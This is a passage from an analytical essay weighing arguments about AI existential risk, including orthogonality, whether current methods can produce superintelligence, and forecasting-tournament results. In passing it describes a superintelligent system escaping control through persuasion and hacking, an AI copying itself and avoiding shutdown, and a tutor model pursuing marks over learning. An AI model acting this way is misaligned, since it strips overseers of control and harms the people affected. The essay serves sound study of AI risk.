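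Swoboda and colleagues name a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, as one of the few scholarly works that oppose this kind of argument. Müller and Cannon object that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim about control, the word covers the whole range of human thought, including asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. In the claim about goals, it means only skill at achieving whatever goal one has. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

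Similar complaints predate this paper. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) paraphrases the critic Maciej Cegłowski as saying that many arguments for work on AI safety depend on "definition tricks". An observer can test for this by replacing the key term with a single definition throughout the argument and checking whether each premise is still believable.

If "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis is easy to believe, since a con artist can be brilliant at fraud and still understand why it is wrong. The claim about control also holds up, because a system much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could escape their control without evaluating whether its goals were good.

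A defender of the charge could reply that such a system would need to be able to question its goals, because otherwise it would keep pursuing ones that have become pointless. But this applies to intermediate goals, which an agent can drop by checking them against its final goal. A general can give up a siege that no longer helps him win without asking whether he should be fighting the war.

So the charge works against careless versions of the argument, but careful defenders can repair the argument. The repaired version supports only the modest claim that a deadly superintelligence is possible and that intelligence alone won't make it kind. This refutes Mitchell's reassurance if she means that any superintelligence would have to care about people, but not if she means only that the ones people build probably will.

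### Whether current methods can produce superintelligence

One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Only 27% of the sample agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics rated the statement 2.4 on average and AI safety researchers 3.6.

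The usual argument is that superintelligence would need some ability that systems built by current methods lack, and that more data and computing power won't provide it. The claim that current systems lack a given ability can be tested. Another of Field's respondents wrote that current language models lack "the reasoning abilities required to synthesise new knowledge". Mathematicians have since used AI to help solve some lesser open problems, and proof-checking software has confirmed some of the results. Those proofs are new knowledge. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, so they don't show that AI can do the same in biology or politics. But the respondent's claim was about new knowledge in general, so it looks too strong.

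Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated current methods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

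Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answers the claim that human-level AI is impossible or far off by pointing to this kind of rapid progress. This is a good answer to the claim that progress has stopped, but a weaker one to the claim that progress will stop before superintelligence, because past progress doesn't prove that progress will continue. One of Field's respondents noted that if Moore's law went on forever, transistors would eventually be smaller than the Planck length, far below the size of an atom. The point is fair, but it shows only that every such trend ends at some point, so a sceptic still has to show that this one will end before superintelligence.

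He also has to say in advance what counts as a current method. Otherwise, if a company connects a language model to a proof checker or trains it in a new way, he can call the result a different method and say he was right all along.

The claim about current methods is disputed, and recent results count against its stronger versions. But the argument is fatally flawed as a reason to think that superintelligence will never be dangerous, because companies can change their methods, and LeCun himself is working on a rival approach. If he is right about language models, superintelligence may take longer to arrive, but that has no bearing on how it would behave.

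### Whether everyone would die

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what would happen if present methods worked, so LeCun's doubts about those methods don't contradict it. To refute the claim, a critic has to accept for the sake of argument that someone builds superintelligence.

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an article by Katja Grace, lays out a common version of the reasoning, which includes these steps:

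- Nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful AI specific goals, and systems produced by machine learning will generally end up with goals other than the ones people trained them for.
- Randomly wrong goals of this kind are probably bad enough to cause extinction.
- Superhuman systems with bad goals, on the scale likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans.

These premises contain the words "generally", "probably" and "likely", and a conclusion can't be more certain than the premises it needs. If each of the three has a 0.9 chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.73. If each has a 0.7 chance, it is 0.34. Either would be an alarming risk, but both are too low to justify the word "would" in the conclusion.

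The argument for danger depends heavily on the premise that a system's goals would be randomly wrong. Suppose a company trains a tutoring system to help children learn, and it ends up pursuing high exam marks instead. That goal is wrong but not random, because marks have a lot to do with learning. If training errors are usually this small, a powerful system might do serious damage without killing anyone. An alarmed expert would reply that even a small error becomes deadly with enough power, since a system that pursues only marks has no use for children who are bad at exams, or for anything else that people value. Goertzel, in his response to the book, thinks that training can shape what language models do. Nobody yet knows which view is right for a system much smarter than its trainers.

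The argument for danger also includes a step from AI taking control to AI killing everyone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a long exchange in 2023 between forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not. One of the sceptics' main arguments was that killing every human is very hard, because people live in so many places. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. That was about eight times the median sceptic's final estimate for an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as extinction or a nearly total and permanent collapse.

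Both groups multiplied probabilities and got opposite answers. The sceptics said that extinction needs many things to go wrong, while the concerned group said that survival needs many things to go right. If extinction needs four independent failures, each with an even chance, its probability is about 6%. If survival needs four independent successes, also with even chances, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Both calculations are correct, so the groups disagree about whether it is extinction or survival that needs many things to happen.

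An observer can make some progress by asking whether each item on a list is necessary. "The AI must want to harm people" is unnecessary, because an AI could kill people as a side effect of something else. "Every AI company must be careful" may also be unnecessary, if the careful companies or a government can stop the rest. Removing the unnecessary items will shorten both lists and make both results less extreme.

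Yudkowsky and Soares would say their premises are stronger than the hedged ones. To establish that, they would need good evidence about how training shapes the goals of systems that nobody has built. Without it, near-certainty of death has too little support, and I would call this gap in their argument disputed because better evidence could still close it. A sceptic can't use the same gap to justify near-certainty of survival.

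### What happened when the two sides argued

None of the three alarming arguments shows that disaster is certain, and none of the sceptical ones rules it out. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether experts would agree more if they explained their reasons to each other properly.

In the 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October, AI experts and superforecasters discussed one another's reasons and could earn money for being persuasive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

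In comments below the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One said a slow exchange of written comments was a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. A third thought strong team identities had made people stubborn. Some people outside the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never really absorbed the arguments about AI.

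The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more contact. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background essays and questioned specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair had to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that would change their minds.

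Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, and hardly any of that came from the sceptics. The discussion had a smaller effect than this suggests, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of the other three had reconsidered how often humans had driven other species extinct, which looks more like the result of an argument.

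Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the failure. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents wrote. A few participants complained that the others had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But these participants had spent far longer on the other side's case than most experts who dismiss it in interviews.

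The institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned ones. People with milder views might have changed their minds more. Scholars who collaborate on research with their opponents report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

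### Looking for evidence that would close the gap

The institute also asked both groups what evidence would change their minds. Participants and staff proposed about 250 ideas, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if someone demonstrated these abilities, and concerned participants would worry less if years went by without a demonstration. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

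The two groups already agreed about much of the future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. They disagreed far more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

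Some of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both observations are true, and it isn't a fallacy to start from either one.

People with different starting points can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose both sides accept that a test result is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who started with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe should move to about 1%, and someone who started at 25% should move to about 77%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

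Track records don't show whose starting point is better. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

Field suspects that ignorance explains some of the scepticism. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. He also asked about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, which may explain the gap. Field also gave each respondent a short passage to read, with no clear effect on their opinions. The sceptics in the 2023 exchange read and argued for weeks, and their median barely moved.

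Reading can still correct particular mistakes. Someone who thinks that people can always switch off a dangerous AI may accept that they sometimes can't after reading how a system could copy itself elsewhere. But if her low estimate of the danger came from the belief that the world changes slowly, the estimate may barely change.
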